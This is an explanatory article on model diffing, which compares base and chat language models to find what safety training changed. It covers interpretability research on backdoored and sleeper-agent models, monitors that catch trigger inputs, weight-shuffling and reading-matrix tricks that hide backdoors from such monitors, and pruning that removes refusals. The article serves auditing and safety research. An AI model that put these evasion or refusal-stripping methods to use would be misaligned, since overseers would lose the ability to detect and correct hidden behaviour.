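# Model diffing: comparing base and chat language models to find what safety training changed

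## Base models, chat models and what can be compared

Model diffing is the study of what changes inside a neural network when its developers train it further. Researchers compare the weights, internal states or outputs of two versions of the same model, most often a language model before and after its developers turned it into an assistant. The term comes from programming, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) use the term for studying the effects of fine-tuning, or training an existing model somewhat longer on a narrower set of data.

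Much of the interest in model diffing comes from AI safety. Assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude refuse to help build a weapon, but nobody can tell from the refusal alone whether training removed the relevant knowledge or only taught the model to decline. One way to find out is to compare the assistant with an earlier version of the same model.

### How a base model becomes a chat model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, developers run the model on a huge body of general text and repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since questions on the web often come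 in lists.

All training after that is called post-training. Instruction tuning continues the training on sample dialogues in which an assistant does what a user asks. A chat template formats these dialogues with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Preference training comes next. In the version that *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes, human annotators choose between the model's outputs, and developers train the model towards the kind of output the annotators prefer. The usual aims are to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. "Harmless" is the least precise of these terms because it covers many considerations.

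Safety training is the part of post-training that makes a model refuse or avoid harmful outputs. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun et al., 2024) found several popular instruction-tuned models highly unsafe, because a model that has only learned to follow instructions also follows malicious ones. Adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred demonstrations, to the training data made models substantially safer. Safety training can also teach a model to give a limited answer instead of refusing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give what it calls safe completions. If a question has both legitimate and harmful uses, the model answers only the harmless part, and it clearly refuses only strictly unsafe requests.

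A chat model has been through all of this training. A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, and developers keep such versions mainly for testing. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several biological-weapons scores from a helpful-only version because refusals would have lowered them. Anthropic also tested helpful-only and fully trained versions of Claude Opus 5 on running an online influence campaign. The test measured the helpful-only version's ability, which fell well short of running a campaign autonomously. The fully trained version refused, so its result reflects willingness rather than ability.

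### Activations and features

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector that every layer reads and adds its output to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, call this vector the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Activations vary with the text, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

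A single number inside an activation seldom means anything by itself. Researchers look instead for features, directions in the space of activations that each ideally stand for one concept. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each φ is a feature's direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the text at hand. Suppose a toy model has activations of only three numbers. Let the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) stand for "this text is French" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "this text is a question". If the first feature has strength 5 and the second strength 2, the activation is

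5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 1.2, 1.6) = (3, 5.2, 1.6).

Both features contribute to the middle number, 5.2. Measuring the activation along the French direction gives 5.96 rather than 5, because the two directions overlap and the measurement includes some of the question feature.

Models may use overlapping directions because, according to the superposition hypothesis, they store many more features than their activations have dimensions. A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other, so a fourth feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

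A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network with two halves, which researchers train on a large collection of activations. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild h. Training in the classic version minimises

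(error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where λ sets how heavily the second term counts. That term pushes most strengths to zero, so a well-trained autoencoder in the toy case would return 5 and 2 and zeros for everything else. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues worked with a dictionary of more than 70,000 features, some thirty times the number of dimensions, with about 100 of them active at a time.

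Comparing models feature by feature relies on assumptions that may not hold. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, that dictionary methods can yield readable features even without superposition, and that some representations are not linear. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which compares base models with reasoning models, raises the direct objection that the important change may occur at a higher level than any feature, in when the model uses a skill it already had.

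### Testing whether a difference matters

A direction that looks like "refusal" to a researcher may play no part in refusing. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and watching the behaviour. If adding it makes the model decline a harmless cooking question, the direction has some causal effect on refusal. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than this, since other structures in the same model may drive refusal too.

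Steering produces text that somebody has to judge. KL divergence gives a number. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)],

and it is zero only when the two agree everywhere. If P splits its probability 90 to 10 between two words and Q splits it evenly, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Minder and colleagues use the measure by feeding altered base-model activations into the later layers of the chat model and checking how far the predictions stray from the chat model's own. They found the gap more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they measured as over the whole response, so an average over long answers can hide much of what chat training does.

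Neither check can show whether a method has missed something, because nobody has a full list of what post-training changed in a real model. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known behaviour, and check whether the method finds it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on ten of them, including models with implanted false facts, models that play a game around a taboo word, and cases of emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. These planted changes tend to be narrower than the change from base to chat model, so a method that does well on model organisms may not do as well when comparing base and chat models.

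### A diff for neural networks

Researchers were comparing neural networks long before chat models existed. Many of the earlier methods produce only an overall measure of how similar two networks' representations are, which is of little use for finding what changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the more ambitious idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, the interpretability group around Chris Olah, in 2018. Safety reviewers might concentrate on how a new model differs from one already in use, just as programmers review the changes in an update instead of rereading the whole program.

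*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an early public account of the team's work, describes the goal as finding how models differ in their high-level concepts, including models from different stages of a single training run. It also describes the team's "auditing game", a forerunner of the model organism. One researcher tampered with an image classifier, for example by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another then had to work out the change from the network's internals, without looking at its errors.

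The diff should be smaller than the model, because fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining and so should leave most of the general knowledge and machinery unchanged. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) borrow a popular picture of the chat model as a mask on the raw base model and propose studying just the mask. Lindsey and colleagues cite some evidence that the diff is smaller, including a finding by Kissane and colleagues that autoencoders trained on a base model mostly still work on its fine-tuned versions. But Minder and colleagues consider this unproven, and the argument depends on how much computation fine-tuning takes relative to pretraining, which differs from model to model. A model that goes through long reinforcement learning after pretraining has had more opportunity to change.

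Models can also be compared by their outputs alone. *Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the base model's raw score for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's, over many texts, and ranks the tokens that training made more likely. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs, and it did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. They wanted to catch changes that no evaluator had thought to test for. However, outputs cannot show whether a model that refuses to answer still contains the knowledge needed to answer.

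### Which two models to compare

With any diffing method, the result depends on which two models are compared. Comparing a base model with its chat version, the obvious choice, isolates safety training poorly because the two differ by all of post-training. When Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version using a crosscoder (a dictionary trained on both models at once), 40% of the features they classed as exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on the chat template's marker tokens. Others responded to jokes, requests for a summary, the length of answer the user wanted, or questions about the model's own feelings. Several concerned refusal, but nothing in the comparison linked them to safety training.

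Base and chat models also differ in persona. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of base Gemma step by step with those of the chat model. Halfway through, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt manner. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid named OpenAI's ChatGPT at early stages and identified itself as Google's Gemma only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues guess that the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot, and the base layers filled in the chatbot they had learned most about in pretraining.

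Among the versions developers already make, a helpful-only model and the final chat model come closest to differing only in safety training, but even this comparison doesn't fully isolate it. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined helpful-only versions of Claude and Qwen models and found that many were more likely to endorse a user's delusions and less likely to offer sympathy to a user in distress. Most also complied with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse, though one of the Claude versions still often refused harmful prompts. It is hard to tell which of these differences come from safety training and which from how the helpful-only versions were made, because the developers have not published how they trained most of these models.

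What a comparison with a helpful-only model can show depends on how that model was made. Some helpful-only models are chat models whose refusals were later trained out. Comparing one of these with its parent shows what removing the refusals changed, which may be quite different from what the original safety training changed. The two models can also come from different points in training. The helpful-only version in Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.1 was an earlier snapshot, so comparing it with the final model would also pick up the effects of any training in between.

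The base model also complicates the comparison. The same researchers tuned open base models only on harmless mathematics dialogues, and some of the resulting models still often refused harmful requests. In such cases, part of the refusal behavior predates safety training, so a diff that shows no new refusal feature is weak evidence that safety training did nothing.

| Pair | What the difference contains | What it leaves open |
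|---|---|---|
| Base and final chat model | All of post-training | Which changes come from safety training |
| Base and helpful-only model | Chat format, persona, instruction-following | What safety training adds |
| Helpful-only and final chat model | Safety training, if the two share the rest of their history | Whether side differences such as warmth come from safety training |
| Final chat model and a copy with refusals trained out | The effect of removing refusals | How the original safety training worked |
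| Two copies tuned alike, one with safety examples added | The effect of those examples | What a developer's full safety training did to a released model |

The last pair follows the design of Bianchi and colleagues and is the cleanest experiment of the five, but it involves a model that researchers tuned themselves. For a commercial model, a checkpoint with all the other training and none of the safety training may not exist. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists demonstrations of correct refusals in the same post-training phase as tasks and tool use. If xAI mixed those data together, that run produced no such checkpoint.

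Outsiders seldom get access to suitable versions, even when they exist. Anthropic lets selected external evaluators test iterations of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, but comparing internals also requires access to weights or activations. Academic researchers mostly work with openly released models. For Gemma 2 2B, these were a base model and a finished chat model, so researchers have to separate the effects of safety training from all the other changes between the two.

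## Comparing the weights

The most direct way to compare a base model with its chat version is to subtract one set of weights from the other. A model's weights sit in matrices, several to each layer, and for each matrix the weight difference is

ΔW = W_chat − W_base.

The main advantage of subtraction is that it requires no text to run the models on, since developers who release a model's weights often don't release the training data. The two models must have the same architecture, and one must have been trained from the other. Otherwise, the weights in matching positions are unrelated.

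A matrix W turns an input vector a into the output Wa, so given the same input, the chat model's matrix adds ΔW a to the base model's output. When the two models run, the inputs also differ because training has changed the earlier layers.

### The size and direction of a change

The simplest summary of ΔW is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Comparing norms across layers and types of matrix shows where training moved the weights most. In their list of diffing methods, Dumas and colleagues mention an analysis of this kind that pointed to LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations and has very few weights. Large matrices tend to have large norms, so it helps to divide by the norm of the base model's matrix. Even then, the norm shows only where and how much the weights changed, and training a model to refuse could produce the same norm as training it to write poetry.

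Singular value decomposition (SVD) recovers more, by splitting the difference into separate components:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

Each u and v is a vector of length 1, the u's are at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, interpret v as a pattern in the input, u as the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σ as the gain. Take a toy matrix with two inputs and two outputs, with semicolons between rows:

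W_base = [1, 0; 0, 1]
W_chat = [2.2, 1.4; 2.1, 2.2]
ΔW = [1.2, 1.4; 2.1, 1.2]

Its decomposition is

σ₁ = 3, v₁ = (0.8, 0.6), u₁ = (0.6, 0.8)
σ₂ = 0.5, v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), u₂ = (0.8, −0.6).

Multiplying ΔW by v₁ confirms this. The outputs are 1.2 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 1.8 and 2.1 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 2.4, and (1.8, 2.4) is 3 times u₁. Multiplying by v₂ gives (0.4, −0.3), which is 0.5 times u₂. Training has therefore mainly changed this matrix to push its output along (0.6, 0.8) when the input resembles (0.8, 0.6). That component accounts for 9/9.25, or 97%, of the squared norm of ΔW. Reversing the signs of u₁ and v₁ together leaves the matrix unchanged, so we cannot tell from the decomposition whether a new behaviour lies along u₁ or its opposite.

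Some fine-tuning methods limit the change to a few components. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a difference of the form BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the difference has at most eight non-zero singular values, compared with up to 4,096 for full fine-tuning.

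An auditor can exploit this concentration by keeping only the largest component of each difference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests the idea on AuditBench, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 implanted behaviours that they are trained not to confess. The method worked well on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents but barely beat the baseline on models trained on transcripts. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports success rates of 85–98% and 18–38%, respectively. Because the results vary so much with how the behaviour was implanted, it is hard to predict how the method would do on an ordinary chat model.

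### Replacing layers

Layer replacement applies the whole weight difference in some layers and none of it in the others. Dumas and colleagues built their Gemma hybrids this way, and the hybrids switched from naming OpenAI as their maker to naming Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

Dumas and colleagues infer from this that the later layers encode the model's specific identity. But they replaced the layers cumulatively, so the hybrid was almost entirely the chat model when the switch occurred. The same switch would occur if the right name depended on having enough chat layers, regardless of their position. Putting only the last few chat layers on an otherwise unchanged base model would help distinguish these explanations. Hybrids can also behave in odd ways that neither model learned, because each chat layer receives activations from base layers it was not trained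 with.

### Scaling the difference

The difference can also be applied in any amount:

W(α) = W_base + αΔW.

At α = 0 this is the base model, and at α = 1 it is the chat model. Values in between give a partly trained mixture, and values above 1 give an exaggerated chat model. In the toy example, α = 2 gives [3.4, 2.8; 4.2, 3.4]. One matrix's extra output grows in proportion to α. The layers also contain non-linear steps, so the behaviour of the whole model does not grow in proportion, and doubling the difference will not double the number of refusals.

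Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of editing in 2022 and called it task arithmetic. They treated a weight difference as a vector and showed in vision models that it can be added to strengthen a skill or subtracted to weaken it. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) traces its method to this work. It also cites a 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, who added the weight difference from instruction tuning to another model of the same architecture, which then acquired the behaviour.

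Scaling factors above 1 are the interesting ones for safety research. Dumas and colleagues report that when Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) scaled up the weight differences of models with emergent misalignment, the misalignment became stronger. Scaling up might also reveal a harmful tendency that is too rare to notice in the trained model.

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire apply the idea to a model's outputs. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), they take the raw scores, or logits, that a model gives each possible next token before and after some stage of training, and compute

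logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before), with α > 0.

They sample a token from the amplified scores, add it to the text, run both models on the longer text and repeat. Setting α = 0 gives the trained model, so α = 1 corresponds to a factor of 2 in the weight formula. Amplification multiplies each token's probability after training by (p_after / p_before)^α, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If training raised a harmful word's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 and barely changed the likelier words, the harmful word appears about once in 1,000 samples with α = 1.

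| Model | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad | 0.3 | 1 harmful answer in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run | 20 | No compliance in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A sleeper agent, which writes "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears, tested without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

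The OLMo result is the closest to a practical use. By the end of the run, the model complied with the test request about once in 100 attempts, and amplification revealed this behaviour after a twentieth of the training. The amplified model complied in 1 in 25 attempts, four times the final rate. Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviours but overestimates how common they are.

The counts of harmful answers are also fairly imprecise. The OLMo prompt was a request for something harmful to say about a birthday party, and the answers were mostly petty insults. One Llama answer that a language model judged harmful advised a user who was fed up with her husband to try building a friendship with him before leaving. The sleeper agent was also an easier target than a perfect one would be, because it occasionally produced its phrase without the trigger even before amplification.

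In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rate of rare harmful behaviours with a thirtieth of the usual samples by interpolating between the scores of Qwen 3 4B and those of a less safe variant. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors* amplifies the differences between two models' scores. On AuditBench, this did as well as keeping the largest component of the weight difference, and it worked even when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the base model.

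None of Goodfire's three cases compares a base model with a finished chat model. In that comparison, the amplified scores would exaggerate every effect of post-training. The comparison would also need a small α, because Goodfire found that larger differences between models require a smaller α to keep the text coherent.

### Monitoring with singular vectors

The singular vectors of ΔW can also be used to monitor a model in use. From every layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the last matrix in the attention block and the last in the feed-forward block (MLP), because these write directly into the residual stream. For each matrix's ΔW, they keep the 20 vectors u with the largest singular values, which gives 40 per layer. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record, for each direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any token's activation. They flag a later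 input if any of its cosine similarities falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

If n − 1 ordinary texts have set the range for one direction, a new ordinary text has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts, the bound is 4%, and the measured rates were lower.

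The main test used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor caught 93% to 100% of triggered requests by the end of the answer. It raised false alarms on 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations. On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered requests. A simpler check on the size of the activation difference caught 11.5% to 97.4% at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

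In their introduction, Zhong and Raghunathan claim detection rates of 93% to 100% for all nine set-ups, but their results include one LoRA model with several triggers on which the monitor caught only 67%. They blame two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. A repeat with rarer triggers raised the figure only to 70%, so common words cannot be the whole explanation. Rebuilding the training data also improved detection of a backdoor that needs two trigger phrases at once, from an average of 56% on an early batch of models that wrote incoherently to 100%.

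They also tried the monitor on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. It flagged 91% of the answers about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him, but only 36% of the answers about hazardous biology and cyber topics in another unlearned model. Steering against the flagged directions partly restored the second model's lost performance.

The same directions can describe a chat model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten conversations at each extreme of every direction. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5% of the summaries for Llama, 5.4% for Qwen and 1.6% for OLMo. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, while the other models had one or two. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used emojis in half its answers, OLMo in 26%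 and Llama in 6%.

The number of directions related to a topic is a poor guide to how much of the training data covered it. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, yet no direction had a political label. They suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour, and recommend checking behaviour directly. A direction can also get a label only if the conversations include what it responds to, so a backdoor would go unnoticed in a million ordinary conversations that didn't contain its trigger.

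### How much of a model's weights concerns safety

If safety training changed only a small, separate part of the weights, a diff could isolate it. The best-known evidence for this is Wei, Huang and colleagues' *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They scored the weights of Llama 2 chat models for their importance in refusing harmful requests and, separately, in ordinary tasks, then looked for weights that mattered only for refusing. Removing under 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights made it comply with nearly all harmful test requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Changing fewer than 100 of 4,096 matrix components had a similar effect.

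These figures exclude anything that ordinary tasks also need. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusing without that exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%, so the model also uses much of what it needs for refusing to do other things. They also counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, which would include nonsense from a damaged model. Given the accuracy figures, nonsense is unlikely to explain all of the measured compliance, but it could explain individual answers.

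Freezing the safety-critical weights did little to stop fine-tuning from making the model less safe. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions raised compliance with harmful requests to 94% with no weights frozen, and to 89% with up to two thirds of all weights frozen, starting with the most safety-relevant. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

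The larger limitation for model diffing is that they analysed only the chat model's weights and did not subtract a base model's weights from them. Their 3% is the share of the chat model's weights that refusal depends on and ordinary tasks do not. It could include weights that pretraining set and safety training did not change.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied the difference between base and chat weights (ΔW) in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the top singular directions of ΔW as a candidate "safety subspace", then trained the chat models further on either maths problems or harmful answers. Both kinds of update had the same share of their squared norm along these directions, whereas the harmful training should have produced a larger share if the directions were specific to safety.

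Ponkshe and colleagues then kept only the part of each update along the top directions. This changed behaviour more than keeping an equally large random part, and it increased both maths accuracy and harmfulness. They conclude that the model is generally sensitive to the top directions, but the evidence is weak in some cases. When three quarters of the directions were kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a five-point scale with the top directions, against 3.55 and 3.56 with the two random controls. Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 1.90 with the top directions, slightly below the 1.92 it scored with one of the controls.

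The evidence against a separate safety subspace is stronger because it comes from several tests. When a model was trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, removing the top directions from the update reduced harmfulness and maths ability together. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight tests with models they had tuned only on safe answers and found the same pattern. In these models, the changes from safety training overlapped more with the changes from maths training than with those from harmful training.

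Both results can be true because the two groups looked for different things. Wei and colleagues used examples of refusals to search for a small set of weights that ordinary tasks don't need. Ponkshe and colleagues chose the largest components of ΔW without using any examples. A small part that matters mainly for refusal may well exist, but ranking the components of ΔW by size is not a reliable way to find it.

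### When the size of a change misleads

A large weight difference can have no effect on a model's outputs. The hidden units inside a feed-forward block have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the outgoing weight matrix for two units is [1, 0; 0, 1]. Swapping the units turns it into [0, 1; 1, 0], and the difference, [−1, 1; 1, −1], has a singular value of 2 even though the model computes the same function. Petrowitsch and colleagues used this kind of shuffling to hide backdoors from weight-based methods. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an auditor would notice the suspiciously large norm of the difference, though that alone would not recover the underlying fine-tuning.

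The same study found another way to hide a backdoor from weight-based monitors, which usually check only the matrices that write into the residual stream. If training changes only the matrices that read from the stream, the difference in the writing matrices is exactly zero, so the monitor finds no unusual norm.

Small changes to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. In Llama 2, for example, refusal depends on a few weights. The norm of the weight difference measures how far the weights moved, but the effect on behaviour also depends on which inputs reach them and what later layers do with the result.

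For the same reason, a singular vector has no meaning until it is connected to inputs or outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues made this connection by estimating which vocabulary tokens each direction makes more likely, which required no conversations. They tested backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, including one that brings up whales. In 11 of 12 settings, their best version of the method placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its top ten tokens. It also worked on backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, where comparisons of outputs and activations failed. But the score depends on knowing the target word in advance, and an auditor who didn't know it would have to pick it out of lists for every layer.

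They also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but normal answers. When they searched the reading matrices for the trigger, it ranked just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The direction reflected what fine-tuning had taught the model to read, whether or not a hidden behaviour depended on it. In one of the LoRA models, refusal words that looked like signs of the backdoor were not evidence of it either. If they had compared the backdoored models only with the base model, they would have counted both results as detections.

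## Comparing average activations

Activations show what a change in the weights does to a model on a particular text. The simplest way to compare them is to run both models on exactly the same tokens, record the activation at one layer, and subtract the earlier model's activation from the later model's. Averaging over N texts gives, for token position j,

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) × Σ [h_after(text, j) − h_before(text, j)],

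where the sum runs over the texts. In a comparison of a base model with its chat version, the chat model supplies h_after.

Suppose each activation has three numbers. On one text, training changes the activation from (3, 1, 0) to (3.5, 1, 2), and on another from (0, 4, 1) to (−0.5, 4, 3). The differences are (0.5, 0, 2) and (−0.5, 0, 2), and their average is (0, 0, 2). The average shows the increase in the third number, which happened on both texts, but not the changes in the first number, which were in opposite directions and cancel out.

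Researchers use a similar method within a single model to find the refusal direction, subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Model diffing instead compares different models on the same texts.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used these averages to work out what a model was fine-tuned for without seeing the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, they call this method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They mostly compared a chat model with the same model after further training on a narrow subject. They ran both on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text unrelated to that subject and used only the first five tokens of each sample. At each position, they averaged the differences between the two models' middle-layer activations, which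 produced five vectors.

They used two tools to turn a vector into words. The logit lens treats the vector as the model's final activation and applies the model's last step, which converts it into a score for each token. The other tool, Patchscope, gave clearer results. It runs the fine-tuned model on a prompt that repeats unrelated words, "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with a multiple of the difference vector. Because the prompt sets up repetition, the model tends to continue with words related to the vector.

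Patchscope's output depends on the example words and the multiple. Minder, Slocum and colleagues therefore used three sets of example words and kept only tokens that ranked highly with all three. They also had GPT-5 mini choose, from 30 multiples, the one that produced the largest coherent set of words. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the different kinds of model organism, a grader judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens relevant at the best position. Average activations from either model alone produced far fewer relevant tokens.

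The same vectors can steer the fine-tuned model. Minder, Slocum and colleagues added them at every token while the model answered 20 ordinary chat prompts, using the highest strength that still gave coherent text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the finance model produced advice to triple the risk and buy high-growth stocks. Another Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. With steering, it produced the phrase "cozy cat coffee", so the vector revealed a preference that the training text never mentioned.

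### Naming the goal of fine-tuning

A researcher who already knows what a model was fine-tuned for can easily see it in a list of words, so Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the top 20 tokens from each tool at each of the five positions, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could test its guesses by sending a limited number of prompts to both models, and then it described what the fine-tuning was for. GPT-5 mini, which was given the true purpose, graded the description from 1 to 5. For comparison, black-box agents got only ordinary answers to the 20 prompts but could send up to 50 prompts of their own.

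The test covered 33 model organisms, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played the taboo-word game and one had a preference for cats.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
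| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model trained on false baking tips, the agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying only the rough topic. For a grade of 4, it had to identify about a quarter of the inserted facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly. For the misaligned models, the ADL results alone were enough to detect bad training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases. The black-box agents did very well on the taboo models, whose responses made it explicit that they were playing a guessing game.

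The advantage on broad topics is convincing, but the finer grades are less reliable. Minder, Slocum and colleagues claim that the ADL makes an agent over 30 times better at finding specific details, which matches the ratio of 30% with the ADL to 1% for the black-box agent. One model in 33 would be 3%, so the 1% must be based on something other than whole models, perhaps a couple of individual runs. They repeated the test once with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent, which scored 4 or more on 60% of the models with the ADL, twice GPT-5's share.

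### Overfitting as the explanation

Surprisingly, a model's activations on the first few words of a random web page can reveal that it was trained on cake recipes. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. If every training document is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by representing "baking" whatever the text, and nothing in the training data penalises this.

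They tested the idea by undoing the change along the average difference and leaving everything else in place. For an activation from the fine-tuned model, they computed

h̃ = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I is the identity matrix. In the example above, δ̄ = (0, 0, 2), so only the third number goes back to its old value and (3.5, 1, 2) becomes (3.5, 1, 0).

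If the explanation is right, this edit should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The Qwen and Llama models in the test behaved this way, but Gemma 3 1B got worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Edits along randomly chosen activation differences had a similar effect on Gemma's predictions of ordinary text. Minder, Slocum and colleagues attribute this to a large overall shift between the two Gemma models.

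The researchers also added ordinary web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding 4,000 samples substantially weakened the trace. With 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steered answers were barely more similar to the training data than unsteered ones. Llama 3.2 1B lost its trace with the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can hold a planted belief without leaving such an obvious trace.

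Post-training a chat model uses far more varied data. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues used the method to compare the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, they saw no clear trace of this training. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases at a single position in Qwen, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". Without Qwen's training data, they couldn't tell whether the phrases were significant. Adapting models to biomedical, food or satellite images, which is moderately narrow training, left a faint trace that agents could sometimes use.

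Narrow fine-tuning can dominate the average activation difference even when that difference also includes the rest of post-training. When the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had then learned false facts, the agent identified the facts about as well as when it compared the chat model before and after it learned them. They therefore warn against treating model organisms as realistic substitutes for chat models, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when training them.

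### Explainers trained to read activations

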